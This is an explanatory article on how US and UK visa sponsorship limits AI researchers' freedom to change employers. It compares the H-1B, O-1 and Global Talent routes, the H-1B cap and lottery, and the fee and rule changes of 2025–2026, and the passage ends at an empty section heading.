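# Visa sponsorship and researchers' freedom to move between AI organizations

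## How does a work visa tie a researcher to an employer?

Many AI researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom are citizens of neither country. Some hold permanent residence and can work where they like. Others can stay only because an employer has asked the government to let them do a particular job, and when that job ends, their right to live in the country usually ends soon after. This arrangement is commonly called sponsorship. It affects nurses and accountants as much as computer scientists, but it raises a particular question in AI research because choosing an employer largely means choosing what to work on.

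A hypothetical AI safety researcher, an Indian citizen, works at a large lab in San Francisco on an H-1B, the main US temporary work visa for jobs that normally require a degree in a specific field. Her employer has begun the paperwork for her green card (US permanent residence). She comes to doubt the lab's research agenda because it puts most of its safety effort into training models to behave well, and she thinks it should put far more into studying how they work internally. A colleague who is a US citizen has the same doubts. Both have to consider money, references and whether anyone else would hire them. But he can resign before deciding what to do next, because his right to live and work in the US doesn't depend on his job.

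Before a researcher on a work visa leaves her employer, she needs to know whether the next one will apply to the government on her behalf and when she could lawfully start there. If nothing is ready, she can stay for a grace period of at most 60 days, according to Duane Morris' *Options for H-1B Workers after Employment Termination* (2023), a law firm's guide. She also needs to know what will happen to her green card application, and whether the rules would let her work on a grant or as a consultant for a while. Her husband and children face the same deadline if their right to stay derives from hers. If she flies home while deciding, she may need a new visa to come back.

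### Visas, status and petitions

US law distinguishes a visa from immigration status, though people use "visa" for both. A visa is a document in the passport that lets its holder travel to a port of entry and ask to enter. A border officer then admits the traveler "for a specified status and period of time", according to the State Department's *What is a U.S. Visa?* Immigration status is the person's legal standing once inside the country. Ohio State University's *What is the difference between a "visa" and an "immigration status"?* describes it as a classification and a length of stay, with rights and responsibilities toward the government.

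A researcher's visa and her immigration status can end at different times. The expiry date on a visa does not determine how long its holder may stay, according to the State Department's *What the Visa Expiration Date Means*. She could have two years left on her visa and no status, or an expired visa and valid status as long as she does not travel abroad. People who talk about "losing a visa" after a layoff nearly always mean losing status.

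A sponsor is the employer or other body whose application to the government supports a foreign worker's right to work. In the United States that application is a petition, in which the sponsor asks the government to approve a named worker for a given job. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets out the H-1B steps in a fixed order. The employer first files a labor condition application with the Department of Labor. Once the department certifies it, the employer sends it with the petition to the Department of Homeland Security. The worker can apply only after that department approves the petition, either for a visa at a consulate abroad or, if she is already in the country under a different status, for a change of status.

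Researchers cannot file their own petitions for an O-1, the US temporary work visa for people with a record of extraordinary ability. An employer or an agent must file for them, according to the regulation reproduced in *8 CFR 214.2(o)* by NAFSA, an association of international educators. In the UK, workers apply for the Skilled Worker visa themselves, for a specific job with a named sponsoring employer. The employer, which needs Home Office approval, must first issue a "certificate of sponsorship", according to the government's guidance page *Skilled Worker visa*.

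The sponsor usually pays much, but not always all, of the cost of an H-1B. The Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #62H* (2009) lists charges that an employer can never pass on to the worker, including a training and processing fee, a $500 fraud-prevention fee, and any penalty for leaving before the employment period ends (state law defines what counts as a penalty). The employer also may not pass on lawyers' fees if doing so would push the worker's pay below the required wage for the job, but salaries at a leading AI lab are probably so far above that wage that the rule gives her little protection. Workers can pay for many other kinds of work visa, according to *Sharing the cost of immigration sponsorship*, an article by the law firm Foster Global. The exceptions it lists are the H-1B and the labor certification, which is the first step of most employer-sponsored green cards.

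Because of the early-leaving rule, the need to find another employer willing to file for her and pay the costs ties a researcher to her sponsor more than any debt does. Quitting and dismissal do differ under one O-1 rule, which requires the employer to pay the reasonable cost of the worker's journey home unless she resigned voluntarily.

Only the sponsor can withdraw a petition. Under the H-1B regulation in NAFSA's *8 CFR 214.2(h)*, approval ends immediately and automatically if the employer withdraws the petition in writing, goes out of business or reports that the worker has left, and nobody can appeal. The O-1 rules are nearly identical. An employer that no longer employs the worker must tell the immigration service in writing, so a sympathetic manager cannot leave a departed researcher's petition in force as a favor. If officials propose to revoke an approval, they notify the employer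 rather than the worker, and the employer gets the chance to reply.

Green card petitions become harder for an employer to cancel over time. Under eCFR's *§ 205.1 Automatic revocation*, an employer can cancel a petition by withdrawing it within 180 days of approval, unless the worker's application for adjustment of status, the last step for applicants inside the country, has already been pending for 180 days. After either 180-day period, the approval remains valid if the employer withdraws, but the job offer ends, so the worker generally needs a new petition from another employer unless she qualifies to carry her application over to a similar job.

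### Three strengths of tie

These arrangements differ most in what happens to the right to stay when the job ends.

Under the strictest visas, a worker's status ends with the job and no other employer can take over the sponsorship. Such visas are rare, but one was the H-1C, a former US classification for registered nurses, whose holders could not change employers. A green card application in its early stages has a similar effect. The economist Wright (2026), in *The Missing Margin*, describes workers at that stage as effectively locked to the sponsoring firm, because changing firms means abandoning the application and starting over. Workers who move lose the application rather than their current status, but the application can be more valuable to someone who intends to settle in the country.

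Most work visas, including the H-1B, the O-1 and the UK Skilled Worker visa, let the holder transfer their status to a new sponsor. An H-1B worker can generally start the new job once the new employer has filed a petition, but a Skilled Worker should wait for confirmation of the new permission, according to the UK guidance page *Update your visa if you change job or employer*.

Finally, some immigration statuses don't depend on an employer. A green card holder can work for any employer or not work at all. In the UK, the nearest equivalent for a researcher without permanent residence is the Global Talent visa, for leaders and potential leaders in a field. Holders can change jobs or stop working without telling the Home Office, according to *Work in the UK as a leader in digital technology*, the government's page on a version of the visa whose listed fields include artificial intelligence.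 Applicants need no job offer and pay the fees themselves, which are £766 to apply plus a healthcare surcharge of usually £1,035 a year.

| Route | Country | Strength of tie |
|---|---|---|
| Green card application, early stages | US | Ends with the job |
| H-1B | US | Can move to a new sponsor |
| O-1 | US | Can move to a new sponsor |
| Skilled Worker | UK | Can move to a new sponsor |
| Green card, once granted | US | Belongs to the person |
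| Global Talent | UK | Belongs to the person |

The three "can move" rows describe the law correctly but may mislead about any particular person. An H-1B holder can change jobs if another employer is willing to sponsor them. If none is, their status ends with the job once the grace period runs out, which makes the H-1B almost as restrictive as the H-1C was. Everybody in those rows is a visa-dependent researcher, someone whose right to stay depends on their current employer's sponsorship, but two such people with identical paperwork can be under very different pressure.

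The difference between them lies in what economists call the outside option, the best alternative a worker could realistically take on leaving the present job. Wright builds a small model around it. A worker who earns a wage *w* can do one of three things:

- stay, and earn *w*;
- accept a raise or promotion, and earn *w* + *g*;
- leave for another firm, and get that firm's wage minus a switching cost, τ.

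Visa rules make it harder for a worker to leave, which the model represents as a higher τ. They don't directly affect raises and promotions (*g*), but the firm sets these partly to keep people who might otherwise go. In the model, the firm's best choice of *g* therefore falls as τ rises, so it offers less to a worker who cannot easily leave. According to Wright, this can happen without any individual manager knowing anyone's visa status, as long as the firm sets company-wide pay and promotion policies in response to the risk of losing people.

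In Wright's model, *g* stands for pay and advancement. For a researcher, it might plausibly also include some say over the research agenda. A lab that gives a researcher with doubts one day a week for her own project does so partly to keep her, and it has less reason to offer the day if she has nowhere else to work. This extends the model by analogy, and Wright does not test it.

### Four things a visa may hinder

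If the researcher decides to act on her doubts, how much her visa status restricts her depends a good deal on what she wants to do.

Moving to a rival lab is probably the easiest course for a researcher on an H-1B visa. The H-1B rules provide for such a move, and a large competitor is likely to have immigration lawyers and a routine for filing petitions. The new petition could still fail, and the researcher may have to begin the green card process again, which can mean a real loss for an Indian citizen.

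Moving to a smaller organization is harder for a researcher on a work visa. A nonprofit of eight people that works on exactly the problem she cares about may never have sponsored anyone. It would have to learn the process, pay for it, and accept the chance of a refusal after months of planning around her arrival. Arnold, Heston and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector* that US immigration law favored large companies and restricted labor mobility, harming AI workers and startups. Their study, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew on agency data and background conversations with people in AI and immigration. It was a preliminary assessment and is now seven years old, so its details need checking against current rules. But the employer must still do the filing, which is the requirement that most plainly burdens a small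 organization.

A researcher who wants to work independently may have no sponsor, because a grant is not an employer. She also cannot easily try independent work while keeping her job. Iowa State University's *Employment Limitations* says the university's H-1B staff cannot earn consulting fees or honoraria from other entities for services performed in the United States. The regulation does allow a second employer to file its own petition, and an agent to file for workers who are traditionally self-employed. By contrast, the Royal Society's *What does the Global Talent visa offer?* lists self-employment, spin-out companies and consultancy among the things a holder can do without asking permission.

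She could also stay and object, by arguing against the agenda in meetings or declining a project. Neither requires a filing, and disagreement with an employer is not a ground for revoking a petition. Under the O-1 rules, a worker does not lose status merely by joining a strike, although the strike does not extend her stay. That rule would not help her if she objected to a research plan alone, because her objection would not be a work stoppage.

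A researcher on a work visa who is fired for being difficult loses her salary and, unless she finds a new sponsor in time, her right to stay in the country. A colleague who is a citizen would lose only the salary, so raising the same objection at work is probably riskier for the visa holder. Whether visa-dependent researchers actually speak up less is a separate, empirical question.

A milder option is to ask for a transfer to another team, but even this can involve the government. An H-1B employer must file an amended petition before any material change in the terms of the job, and Thomas Jefferson University's *Department's Guide to Visa Sponsorship* warns that status depends on the specific job, work location and employer in the petition. Someone has to check whether a transfer counts as material, though a switch between two research groups in the same building may well not.

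### The comparison with non-compete clauses

Besides immigration law, non-compete clauses can keep a researcher from leaving for a competitor. Employers in many places use these contract terms to bar employees from working for rivals for some time after they leave. California, where the hypothetical lab is, does not enforce most of them. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract to the extent that it restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business. According to Armstrong Teasdale's *California Noncompete, Nonsolicitation Ban Impacts Businesses Outside State*, courts have read the section broadly and have also refused to enforce agreements not to recruit former colleagues or solicit customers. The exceptions include the sale of a business and the dissolution of a partnership.

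Another California law took effect on January 1, 2024. It makes a void noncompete clause unenforceable regardless of where and when the parties signed it, and an employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*). The legislature acted partly because employers had kept giving staff clauses that were plainly void, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Strengthens Business and Professions Code Prohibiting Employee Noncompete Agreements* (2023). Such a clause can presumably still frighten someone who does not know it is void.

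Confidentiality duties and unvested stock may discourage both a researcher on a work visa and a colleague who is a citizen from leaving. But an ordinary employment contract in California generally cannot stop either of them from joining a rival, so immigration status can be the larger legal restraint on the visa holder.

Visa sponsorship restricts a researcher in almost the opposite way to a non-compete agreement. A non-compete bars her for a limited time from the jobs most like her old one, but she can still retrain, take a year off or work in an unrelated field. With a sponsored visa, her easiest move is to a rival lab that will file a petition for her, and her status does not cover a year off or a year of unpaid work on her own ideas.

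## How does a researcher on an H-1B move to another employer?

A researcher on an H-1B can move from one AI company to another within weeks and start work before the government has approved the move. Moving from a university to an AI company can take more than a year and depends partly on luck, because the H-1B cap, the yearly limit on new H-1B workers, covers companies but not universities.

### The steps of a move

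The new employer first offers the researcher a job that qualifies for an H-1B, as research posts at AI labs generally do. It then files a labor condition application with the Labor Department, promising to pay her either what it pays its own comparable staff or the prevailing wage for that occupation in that area, whichever is higher, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New H-1B Fee and Other Recent H-1B Developments* (2025). The department normally takes about seven working days to process the application. A large lab may not have to wait, because an employer can use an approved application it already has for the same work, according to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #62W* (2016).

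The new employer sends the approved application to the immigration service with a new petition. She can then start the new job immediately under a rule called H-1B portability. The petition must be serious ("nonfrivolous" in the statute), and the employer must file it before her authorized stay runs out. She must also already be in H-1B status or have a timely extension pending. Portability does not help someone in another status, according to *U.S. Department of Homeland Security Issues Final Rule on Immigrant Visa Petition*, a summary of the 2016 regulation by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

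A researcher on an H-1B has good reason not to resign before the new employer files its petition, because without a job or a pending petition she would have to rely on the grace period to stay in the country. A cautious researcher might keep her old job until the new petition is approved, which delays her move but protects her if the petition is denied.

She can work for the new employer until the immigration service decides on the new employer's petition. Workers who extend their stay with the same employer can generally work for only 240 days while they wait, but Fisher Phillips notes that this limit does not apply to portability. If the petition is denied, she has to stop working there. She might be able to return to her old job if the old employer will take her back and has not yet reported her departure, which would have ended the old approval. The old employer may be unwilling if she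 left after a quarrel over the research agenda.

She can also move again while the first petition is still pending if another employer files a petition for her. Lawyers call these successive filings bridge petitions. Moving again this way is riskier than a single move, because if her original period of stay has expired and the earlier petition fails, the later one generally fails too.

Travel is a smaller complication. According to Temple University's *Portability of H-1B status*, a worker who has changed employers may re-enter on the unexpired visa she obtained for the old job, but she should show the approval notice for the new one. She does not have that notice until the new petition is approved, so a slow decision can keep her from visiting her parents or attending a conference abroad. Her husband and children do not need to do anything unless the new petition asks for a later end date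 than the one on their own papers, in which case they will need extensions.

### Fees and the six-year limit

Government fees for an initial H-1B petition ranged from $960 to $7,380 in late 2025, depending on the employer's size, type and number of H-1B staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The fees for a change of employer are much the same. The top figure includes a $4,000 fee for employers with at least 50 US employees, more than half of them on H-1B or L-1 visas (the L-1 is for transfers within a multinational company). Few AI labs are likely to be close to that share. Other employers would pay at most $3,380, plus legal fees and the charge for premium processing if they choose it, which commits the immigration service to act within 15 business days.

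The same rules on who pays apply to a move and a first hire, so the new employer usually pays most of the cost. These fees are very small compared with a lab researcher's salary, so an employer that refuses to file probably has another reason, such as the paperwork or the risk that the petition will be denied.

Changing employers does not reset the limit on H-1B status, which is generally six years. University of Colorado Boulder's *H-1B Scholars* adds that time in L status counts toward the limit, except time as a dependent. A researcher who spent two years on an L-1 after transferring from her company's London office therefore has four years left when she switches to an H-1B. Workers far enough into a green card application can stay beyond six years. An employer that hires anyone else in year five gets perhaps a year of work before it needs a plan for keeping them.

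### Who has to go through the cap

Congress allows 65,000 people a year to receive initial H-1B status, plus up to 20,000 who hold a US master's degree or higher. An employer that wants one of these places has to register the worker in March. In 2026, registration ran from March 4 to March 19 and cost $215 per worker, according to EY's *USCIS announces that initial FY 2027 H-1B cap registration period will open* (2026). If there are too many registrations, the immigration service holds a lottery. An employer whose worker is selected then has at least 90 days to file a petition, and the job can start in October at the earliest.

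Petitions outside the cap do not go through the lottery and can be filed at any time of year. A footnote in the Department of Homeland Security's proposed rule *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) lists which petitions these are. A petition is outside the cap if the employer is a university, a nonprofit related to or affiliated with one, a nonprofit research organization or a government research organization. It is also outside the cap if the worker was already counted against the cap in an earlier year and wants to change jobs or extend her stay within the six-year limit.

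A researcher who entered on an H-1B through a company has already been counted against the cap, so she does not need a new place under it when she changes employers. Universities are exempt from the cap, so a researcher who entered through one has not been counted, however long she has held H-1B status. She needs a place under the cap the first time she leaves exempt employment for a company.

Suppose a researcher starts at a university on an H-1B in January 2025 without ever having been counted against the H-1B cap. A year later she moves to a nonprofit research institute that is also exempt from the cap. The institute files a petition, and she starts work under portability without entering the lottery. In May 2027 an AI lab offers her a job. The March registration window has closed, so the lab has to wait until March 2028 to register her. If she is selected, she can start in October 2028,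 17 months after the offer. By then she will have used three years and nine months of the six years H-1B status allows, so she can work at the lab for two years and three months unless a green card application extends her stay.

If she loses the March 2028 lottery, her earliest start moves to October 2029. If she loses again, it moves to October 2030, when she has three months left. Her chances are better than they used to be. Some clients of the immigration law firm BAL had more than 60% of their candidates selected in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workers' H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework*. At a 60% chance each year, she would lose twice in a row about one time in six.

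Another researcher, whose CV could be nearly identical to the first's, goes in the reverse order. She wins a place in the H-1B lottery through a lab and starts there in October 2024. She moves to the nonprofit institute in January 2027, to the university in January 2028 and back to a lab, the same one or a rival, in January 2029. Each move takes one petition and no lottery, so she never has to wait for March to change jobs. By the last move, she has used four years and three months of H-1B time.

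A safety researcher on an H-1B who doubts her for-profit lab's agenda has almost certainly been counted against the cap already, since the lab could not normally have hired her otherwise. The cap therefore doesn't stop her from leaving for a rival, a university or a small nonprofit, or from coming back if the nonprofit runs out of money. It mainly keeps university researchers out of the labs, as well as out of startups and nonprofits that don't qualify for the exemption.

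Foreign students with science and engineering degrees can generally work for up to three years after graduating without an H-1B, and many people at labs presumably start this way. A graduate who leaves a lab for an exempt nonprofit during that time can get an H-1B there without going through the lottery. But she still hasn't been counted against the annual cap, so to return to industry she would have to wait for the March lottery. If she expects to want a lab job later, she may do better to stay until the lab has won her a place under the cap, which gives her a real but temporary incentive not to move.

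The regulation offers a partial way around the cap. While a researcher keeps her job at an exempt employer, a company can petition to employ her as well, without going through the lottery. She might spend half the week at each. If she gives up the exempt job, the company's petition becomes subject to the cap.

### Which nonprofits are exempt

An independent nonprofit is exempt from the H-1B cap only if it is a research organization. Since January 2025, the regulation has required research to be a "fundamental activity" of the organization. Before that, the organization had to be "primarily engaged" in research. The newer wording helps organizations that combine research with teaching or policy work qualify.

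A nonprofit that runs alignment experiments or tests models for dangerous capabilities should have a good case for exemption from the H-1B cap. One that makes grants, organizes fellowships or lobbies legislators has a weaker case, unless it also does a fair amount of research. A nonprofit may also qualify through a formal tie to a university. A public benefit corporation such as Anthropic is a for-profit company, and its stated mission doesn't help it qualify.

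The main proposals of 2026 would not change the definitions of a cap-exempt employer. Forum Together's *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program* (2026), an explainer by an immigration advocacy group, covers ten changes made or planned since January 2025, and none of them redefines an exempt employer. But DHS put a revision of the exemptions on its rulemaking agenda in 2025, so the definition could still narrow. The 2026 fee proposal would also make exempt status more important. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, notes that the new fee would apply regardless of company size or nonprofit status, but not to cap-exempt employers.

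### Do the changes of 2025 and 2026 affect a move inside the country?

The Trump administration has changed or proposed to change much of the H-1B program since September 2025. Most of the attention has gone to two very large fees, but neither would normally apply when an H-1B researcher moves between US companies.

| Change | Position in autumn 2026 | Company to company, already counted | University to company, never counted |
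|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 fee | Blocked in court, appeal pending | Not normally | Not normally |
| $103,265 fee | Proposed | No | Yes |
| Wage-weighted selection | In force | No | Yes |
| Higher wage floors | Proposed | Yes | Yes |
| Review of employers' layoffs | Ordered in September | Yes | Yes |
| Slower decisions | Reported by lawyers and press | Yes, mostly after she starts | Yes |

On September 19, 2025, President Trump issued a proclamation restricting the entry of new H-1B workers unless their employers paid a $100,000 fee. The fee was aimed at people abroad. It does not apply to workers who transfer to a new H-1B employer inside the country, according to Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026), written by lawyers at Masuda Funai. The lawyers warn, however, that the restriction may apply if the immigration service finds that a worker cannot complete the transfer in the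 United States and must collect a visa abroad. This could happen to a researcher whose status lapsed before the new employer filed.

Courts have disagreed about whether the fee is legal. In December 2025, a federal district court in Washington, D.C., upheld it in a case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce, ruling that it fell within the president's authority over entry into the country. On June 8, 2026, a federal district court in Massachusetts struck it down in a case brought by twenty states. The National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026) reports that the Massachusetts court held that the fee was in effect a tax, which the president's power over entry does not cover, and that the agencies had broken rulemaking procedure.

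By June 12 the government could charge the fee again while an appeals court considered a request to suspend the Massachusetts ruling, according to the University of Michigan's *$100,000 H-1B Fee Invalidated* (2026). The First Circuit refused that request on July 24, which blocked the fee again. The court thought the government was unlikely to win, partly because Congress had not clearly authorized such a fee, according to Clark Hill's *First Circuit Reinstates District Court’s Order Vacating $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). On September 18 the president extended the proclamation to September 21, 2027, without addressing these rulings. The government cannot collect the fee for now, but its appeal continues, the Washington case is also on appeal, and the Supreme Court may have to settle the matter.

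The fee has indirectly affected moves inside the country. In its first eight months, initial petitions by exempt employers for workers abroad fell by 91%, according to a Congressional Research Service report of October 14, 2026, as summarized in IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026). Companies subject to the cap also cut back on hiring from abroad, and lawyers quoted by Bloomberg Government attribute the high selection rates of 2026 to this. The fee therefore probably improved a university researcher's chances of joining a lab, though her new employer did not have to pay it. If the courts keep the fee blocked and employers start recruiting abroad again, her chances may fall.

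On August 25, 2026, DHS proposed a $103,265 fee on every H-1B petition subject to the cap, whether the worker is in the United States or abroad. DHS calculated the amount by dividing about $8.78 billion in government immigration costs by an expected 85,000 petitions. A lab would owe the full fee to hire a university researcher who hasn't been counted against the cap, but wouldn't owe it to hire a researcher from a rival lab who has already been counted.

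DHS argues that employers can afford the fee because the median H-1B worker earns $133,000 a year, or $798,000 over six years. But an employer that hires someone late in those six years has less time over which to spread the fee. The researcher in the example above had two years and three months left when she reached the lab, so the fee would come to about $46,000 for each year of work, compared with about $17,000 for someone with the full six years ahead. A leading lab might pay that for a person it badly wanted, but a startup or a nonprofit outside the exemption often could not. DHS expects some small employers to file fewer petitions. The proposal was not yet final when the October report appeared.

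Since February 27, 2026, the H-1B lottery has favored higher wages. The Labor Department sorts pay for each occupation and area into four levels, and a worker gets one entry at the lowest level and four at the highest. Under the wage levels in use in late 2025, the lowest began at roughly the 17th percentile of local pay for the occupation and the highest at roughly the 67th. A researcher with an offer from a leading lab would probably get four entries. If a small safety nonprofit that isn't exempt from the H-1B cap offered her much less for similar work, she might get one or two. The change doesn't affect researchers already counted against the cap, but it gives those who haven't been counted a reason to choose the employer that pays most.

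**Higher wage floors** are the only proposal in the group that would apply to every H-1B move, because every petition needs a wage filing. The Labor Department published the proposal on March 27, 2026, according to Mercer's *Roundup* (2026). It would raise the entry-level minimum from about the 17th percentile of local pay to the 34th, with large increases at the higher levels too. This would have little effect on labs, which pay far above these floors, but it might affect a startup that pays mostly in stock. Universities and nonprofit research organizations have had separate prevailing wages, which reduces the effect on some of the places a safety researcher might go.

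An executive order of September 18, 2026, directs the agencies that review H-1B petitions to consider whether the employer has laid off US workers in similar jobs within the past year, or plans to. Existing law does not automatically bar an employer from hiring H-1B workers because of such layoffs. But a researcher with offers from two labs now has some reason to avoid the one that has just cut a research team.

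DHS also proposed in October to stop its officers from generally deferring to earlier approvals when a worker asks for an extension. That deference covers only cases with the same parties and the same facts, according to Prokerala's *US rule on H-1B extensions would hit Indians hardest*, so a researcher who changes employers cannot count on it. This gives her a modest reason to stay, since an extension with her current employer is safer than a new employer's petition. The proposal would remove that advantage by making it riskier to stay, without making it easier to move.

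Boundless, an immigration company, reports in *USCIS Processing Delays in 2026* that its own data show longer processing times and delays even in premium processing. In November, Bramwell (2026), in *H-1B Visa Workers are Fed Up and Abandoning American Tech Jobs*, listed delays and new fees among the reasons technology workers are leaving the country. Portability reduces the harm, because a researcher can work while she waits. But she may spend months in the new job knowing that a denial would end it, after her old employer has filled her place. A researcher who prefers to have the approval before resigning has to stay in the old job until it comes.

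*Is America losing Indian talent?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that Yash Sharma, a Google software engineer, called the United States a "golden prison" and planned to leave for the UK on a Global Talent visa after six years on an H-1B. He complained about constantly changing policy and his poor prospects of permanent residence, but he did not describe being unable to change employers. The same article reports that IBM is ending US visa sponsorship for most positions in its largest division, where affected employees must consider transferring abroad or leaving by the end of the year. If other companies did the same, H-1B portability would remain law, but researchers would have fewer employers to move to.

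## Is a researcher on an O-1 freer to move?

A researcher on an O-1 usually takes longer to change companies than one on an H-1B, because she cannot start the new job until the immigration service approves the new employer's petition. But she can move from a university to a company far more easily than an H-1B holder, since the O-1 has no cap and no lottery. Each new employer must prove again that she is near the top of her field, which may be hard if her best work is confidential.

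### What a researcher has to prove

The O-1A is the version of the O-1 for people in science, education, business or athletics who are among "the small percentage who have arisen to the very top" of their field. A Nobel Prize or an award of similar standing meets the evidence requirement by itself. Anyone else needs at least three of the eight kinds of evidence below. Most of the examples come from *O-1 Beneficiaries* (2025), a chapter of the policy manual for officers at US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides petitions.

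| Evidence | What an AI researcher might show |
|---|---|
| Prizes | A conference award, some dissertation awards |
| Selective membership | A fellowship of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence |
| Coverage of her work | An article that discusses her research, or her team's if it mentions her |
| Judging others' work | Peer review for a journal or conference |
| Major original contributions | A highly cited paper, or widely used code or data |
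| Scholarly articles | Journal or conference papers |
| A critical role | A research post at a distinguished company, with letters explaining what she did |
| High pay | Pay statements set against a salary survey |

A researcher who has spent a few years at a leading lab and published along the way can probably meet three of the O-1 criteria through peer review, papers and pay. She must have completed the reviews, not just been invited to do them. She must be a listed author of the papers, but she need not be first author, and the papers need not have been cited. The high pay can be past or future, so a researcher who wants to leave a lab for a nonprofit at a third of the salary can use what the lab paid her.

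If a petition meets three criteria, the officer then weighs all the evidence together and decides whether the researcher is at the top of her field. Citations, invitations to speak and experience at leading institutions matter more at this second step. A junior researcher with two co-authored papers, some peer reviewing and a high salary could pass the first step but fail the second.

She must also continue to work in her area of ability. A switch from training methods to interpretability, the study of how models work internally, probably stays within that area. A machine learning researcher who takes a job in AI policy may need to do more to show that the job is in the same area.

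*Extraordinary ability or extraordinary marketing?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that USCIS approved 93.9% of the O petitions it decided in fiscal year 2025. Employers and agents filed 33,808 that year, up from 20,674 four years earlier. These figures include artists, athletes and some of their assistants. For the O-1A alone, *The Extraordinary Ability Visa Most People Overlook*, on the anonymous website h1bagent, reports 9,490 approvals out of 10,010 petitions (94.8%) in fiscal year 2023 and attributes the figures to a USCIS fact sheet. Neither rate measures a typical researcher's chances, because lawyers tend to file for people they expect to succeed.

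The rates may also be becoming outdated. The approval rate for the EB-1A, a green card with a similar name and standard, had dropped to 32% by mid-2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Rejections Surge for Melania Trump's 'Einstein Visa' Category* (2026). Since August, USCIS officers have also been able to deny a thinly documented application without first asking for more evidence, according to Times of Oman's *US tightens immigration benefit processing rules* (2026).

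### When the work is unpublished

Labs keep some research confidential for commercial or security reasons. A researcher who has done three years of such work may have no recent papers for others to cite and no press coverage.

The rules partly allow for this. If a criterion does not readily apply to someone's occupation, the employer can offer comparable evidence. USCIS gives the example of an industry worker who presents at a major trade show instead of publishing. But officers do not accept a substitute just because the person cannot meet the criterion. Many AI researchers in industry publish, so an officer might conclude that the publication criterion applies and that a researcher without papers does not meet it.

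She can still rely on letters about her contributions and her role, but her old employer has some influence over this evidence. According to NAFSA's copy of the regulation, a responsible person at the organization where she did the work must sign documents that show her achievements, such as affidavits and contracts. Recognized experts elsewhere can also write about her ability, but they have to explain how they know about it, which is awkward if the work is secret. A lab that has just lost a researcher after a dispute over its agenda may be slow to describe her confidential achievements for a rival's petition. She can presumably reuse letters from her first O-1 petition, though these will not cover what she has done since.

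A researcher needs less help from her lab to gather payslips, published papers and completed reviews. If she expects to leave on an O-1 one day, she therefore has a reason to prefer projects she can publish, whatever she thinks of their merits.

### Why it has no cap, and how long it lasts

Before the Immigration Act of 1990, people with national or international acclaim could enter under a "prominence" category of the H-1B. The act moved them into new classifications, including the O, according to a proposed rule in the Federal Register. It also capped the H-1B but not the O-1, presumably because Congress expected the O-1's higher standard to keep numbers down. The O-1 has no nationality restriction either, according to *O-1 Visa*, a guide by the law firm Locke Immigration. An employer can file in any month, up to a year before it needs the worker.

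An O-1 is formally for an "event", which can be a scientific project or an academic year. USCIS approves it for the time the event needs, up to three years, and can then extend it by up to a year at a time so that the worker can finish the event. The O-1 has no six-year limit, and the University of Houston tells its staff that extensions can continue indefinitely.

An O-1 holder can get up to three more years for a new event, and a new phase of the same research can count as a new event, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's alert *Updated USCIS Guidance for O Visa Petition Adjudications* (2025). A researcher who changes employers to start a new project may therefore get another three years, while one on an H-1B gets only what remains of the six-year limit.

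The same revision of the guidance deleted a sentence under which officers were not to deny a new employer's extension request solely because the event or employer had changed. The lawyers expected the revision as a whole to help applicants, and the deletion may have little effect in practice, but a researcher who changes employers can no longer cite that sentence.

The October proposal to end deference to earlier approvals also covers the O-1, according to Colon (2026) in *USCIS to Discontinue Automatic Acceptance of Prior Approvals for Work Visa Renewals*. If it takes effect, a researcher on one-year extensions could face a new judgment of her ability every year.

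### Waiting for approval

A researcher on an O-1 cannot work for a new employer until that employer has filed a new petition and USCIS has approved it, according to Stony Brook University's *Maintaining O-1 Status*. The University of Houston says the same and adds that H-1B portability does not cover the O-1.

The O-1 regulation lets a worker work only during the period for which a petition is valid. If USCIS approves a petition after the requested start date, that period generally begins on the day of approval. The regulation makes an exception for professional athletes, but not for scientists who move between labs. An athlete traded to another team can keep playing for 30 days, and longer if the new team files a petition within that time.

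The researcher can stay in her old job on full pay while she waits, so she won't have resigned if USCIS denies the petition. The new employer has to hold the position open, which is probably easier for a large lab than for a startup with one urgent vacancy.

Premium processing shortens the wait. The 15-business-day deadline applies to O-1 petitions too, according to Emory University's *USCIS to Increase Premium Processing Fee*. The service has cost $2,965 since March 1, 2026, according to University of Hawaii at Manoa's *USCIS to Increase Premium Processing Fees on March 1, 2026* (2026). But according to Clark Hill, USCIS can meet the deadline with an approval, a denial or a request for more evidence. Such a request is a real possibility for an O-1 petition because USCIS has to judge the researcher's standing.

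The government may soon lengthen the premium processing deadline. Hindustan Times reported on the proposed rule in October (*US visa rule change*, 2026), and the proposal had cleared White House review by December 6 (*US premium processing rule for foreign workers clears White House review*, 2026). An O-1 researcher would spend the extra days in her old job, while an H-1B researcher using portability would already have started her new one.

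### The same move under each visa

Suppose two researchers at a San Francisco lab accept jobs at the same rival on Monday, March 1, 2027. One has an H-1B and has already been counted against the cap. The other has an O-1. The rival pays for both petitions to get premium processing, which currently has a 15-day deadline.

The timetable below allows about seven working days for the H-1B's labor condition application. The O-1 does not require one, but the rival must gather the evidence and a written advisory opinion from a peer group or an expert in the field. Four weeks is a plausible guess for gathering both.

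| Step | H-1B | O-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the offer | March 1 | March 1 |
| New employer files | March 12 | March 29 |
| USCIS must act by | April 2 | April 19 |
| Earliest start | March 15 | April 20 |
| Earliest start if USCIS asks for more evidence | March 15 | June 2 |

The last row assumes that USCIS asks for evidence on the final day, that the rival takes three weeks to answer, and that USCIS then uses all of the new 15-day period. In that case, the H-1B researcher can start 11 weeks before her colleague, compared with five weeks if all goes smoothly. If she waits for approval before resigning and USCIS doesn't ask for evidence, she starts by April 5. Her lead then shrinks to about two weeks, all of it due to the time it takes to prepare the O-1 petition.

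The university researcher in the earlier example received a lab's offer in May 2027 and could not start on an H-1B until October 2028. On the timetable above, an O-1 would let her start by July 2027. The lab would also avoid the $103,265 fee that DHS has proposed for H-1B petitions subject to the cap.

### Agents and companies of one's own

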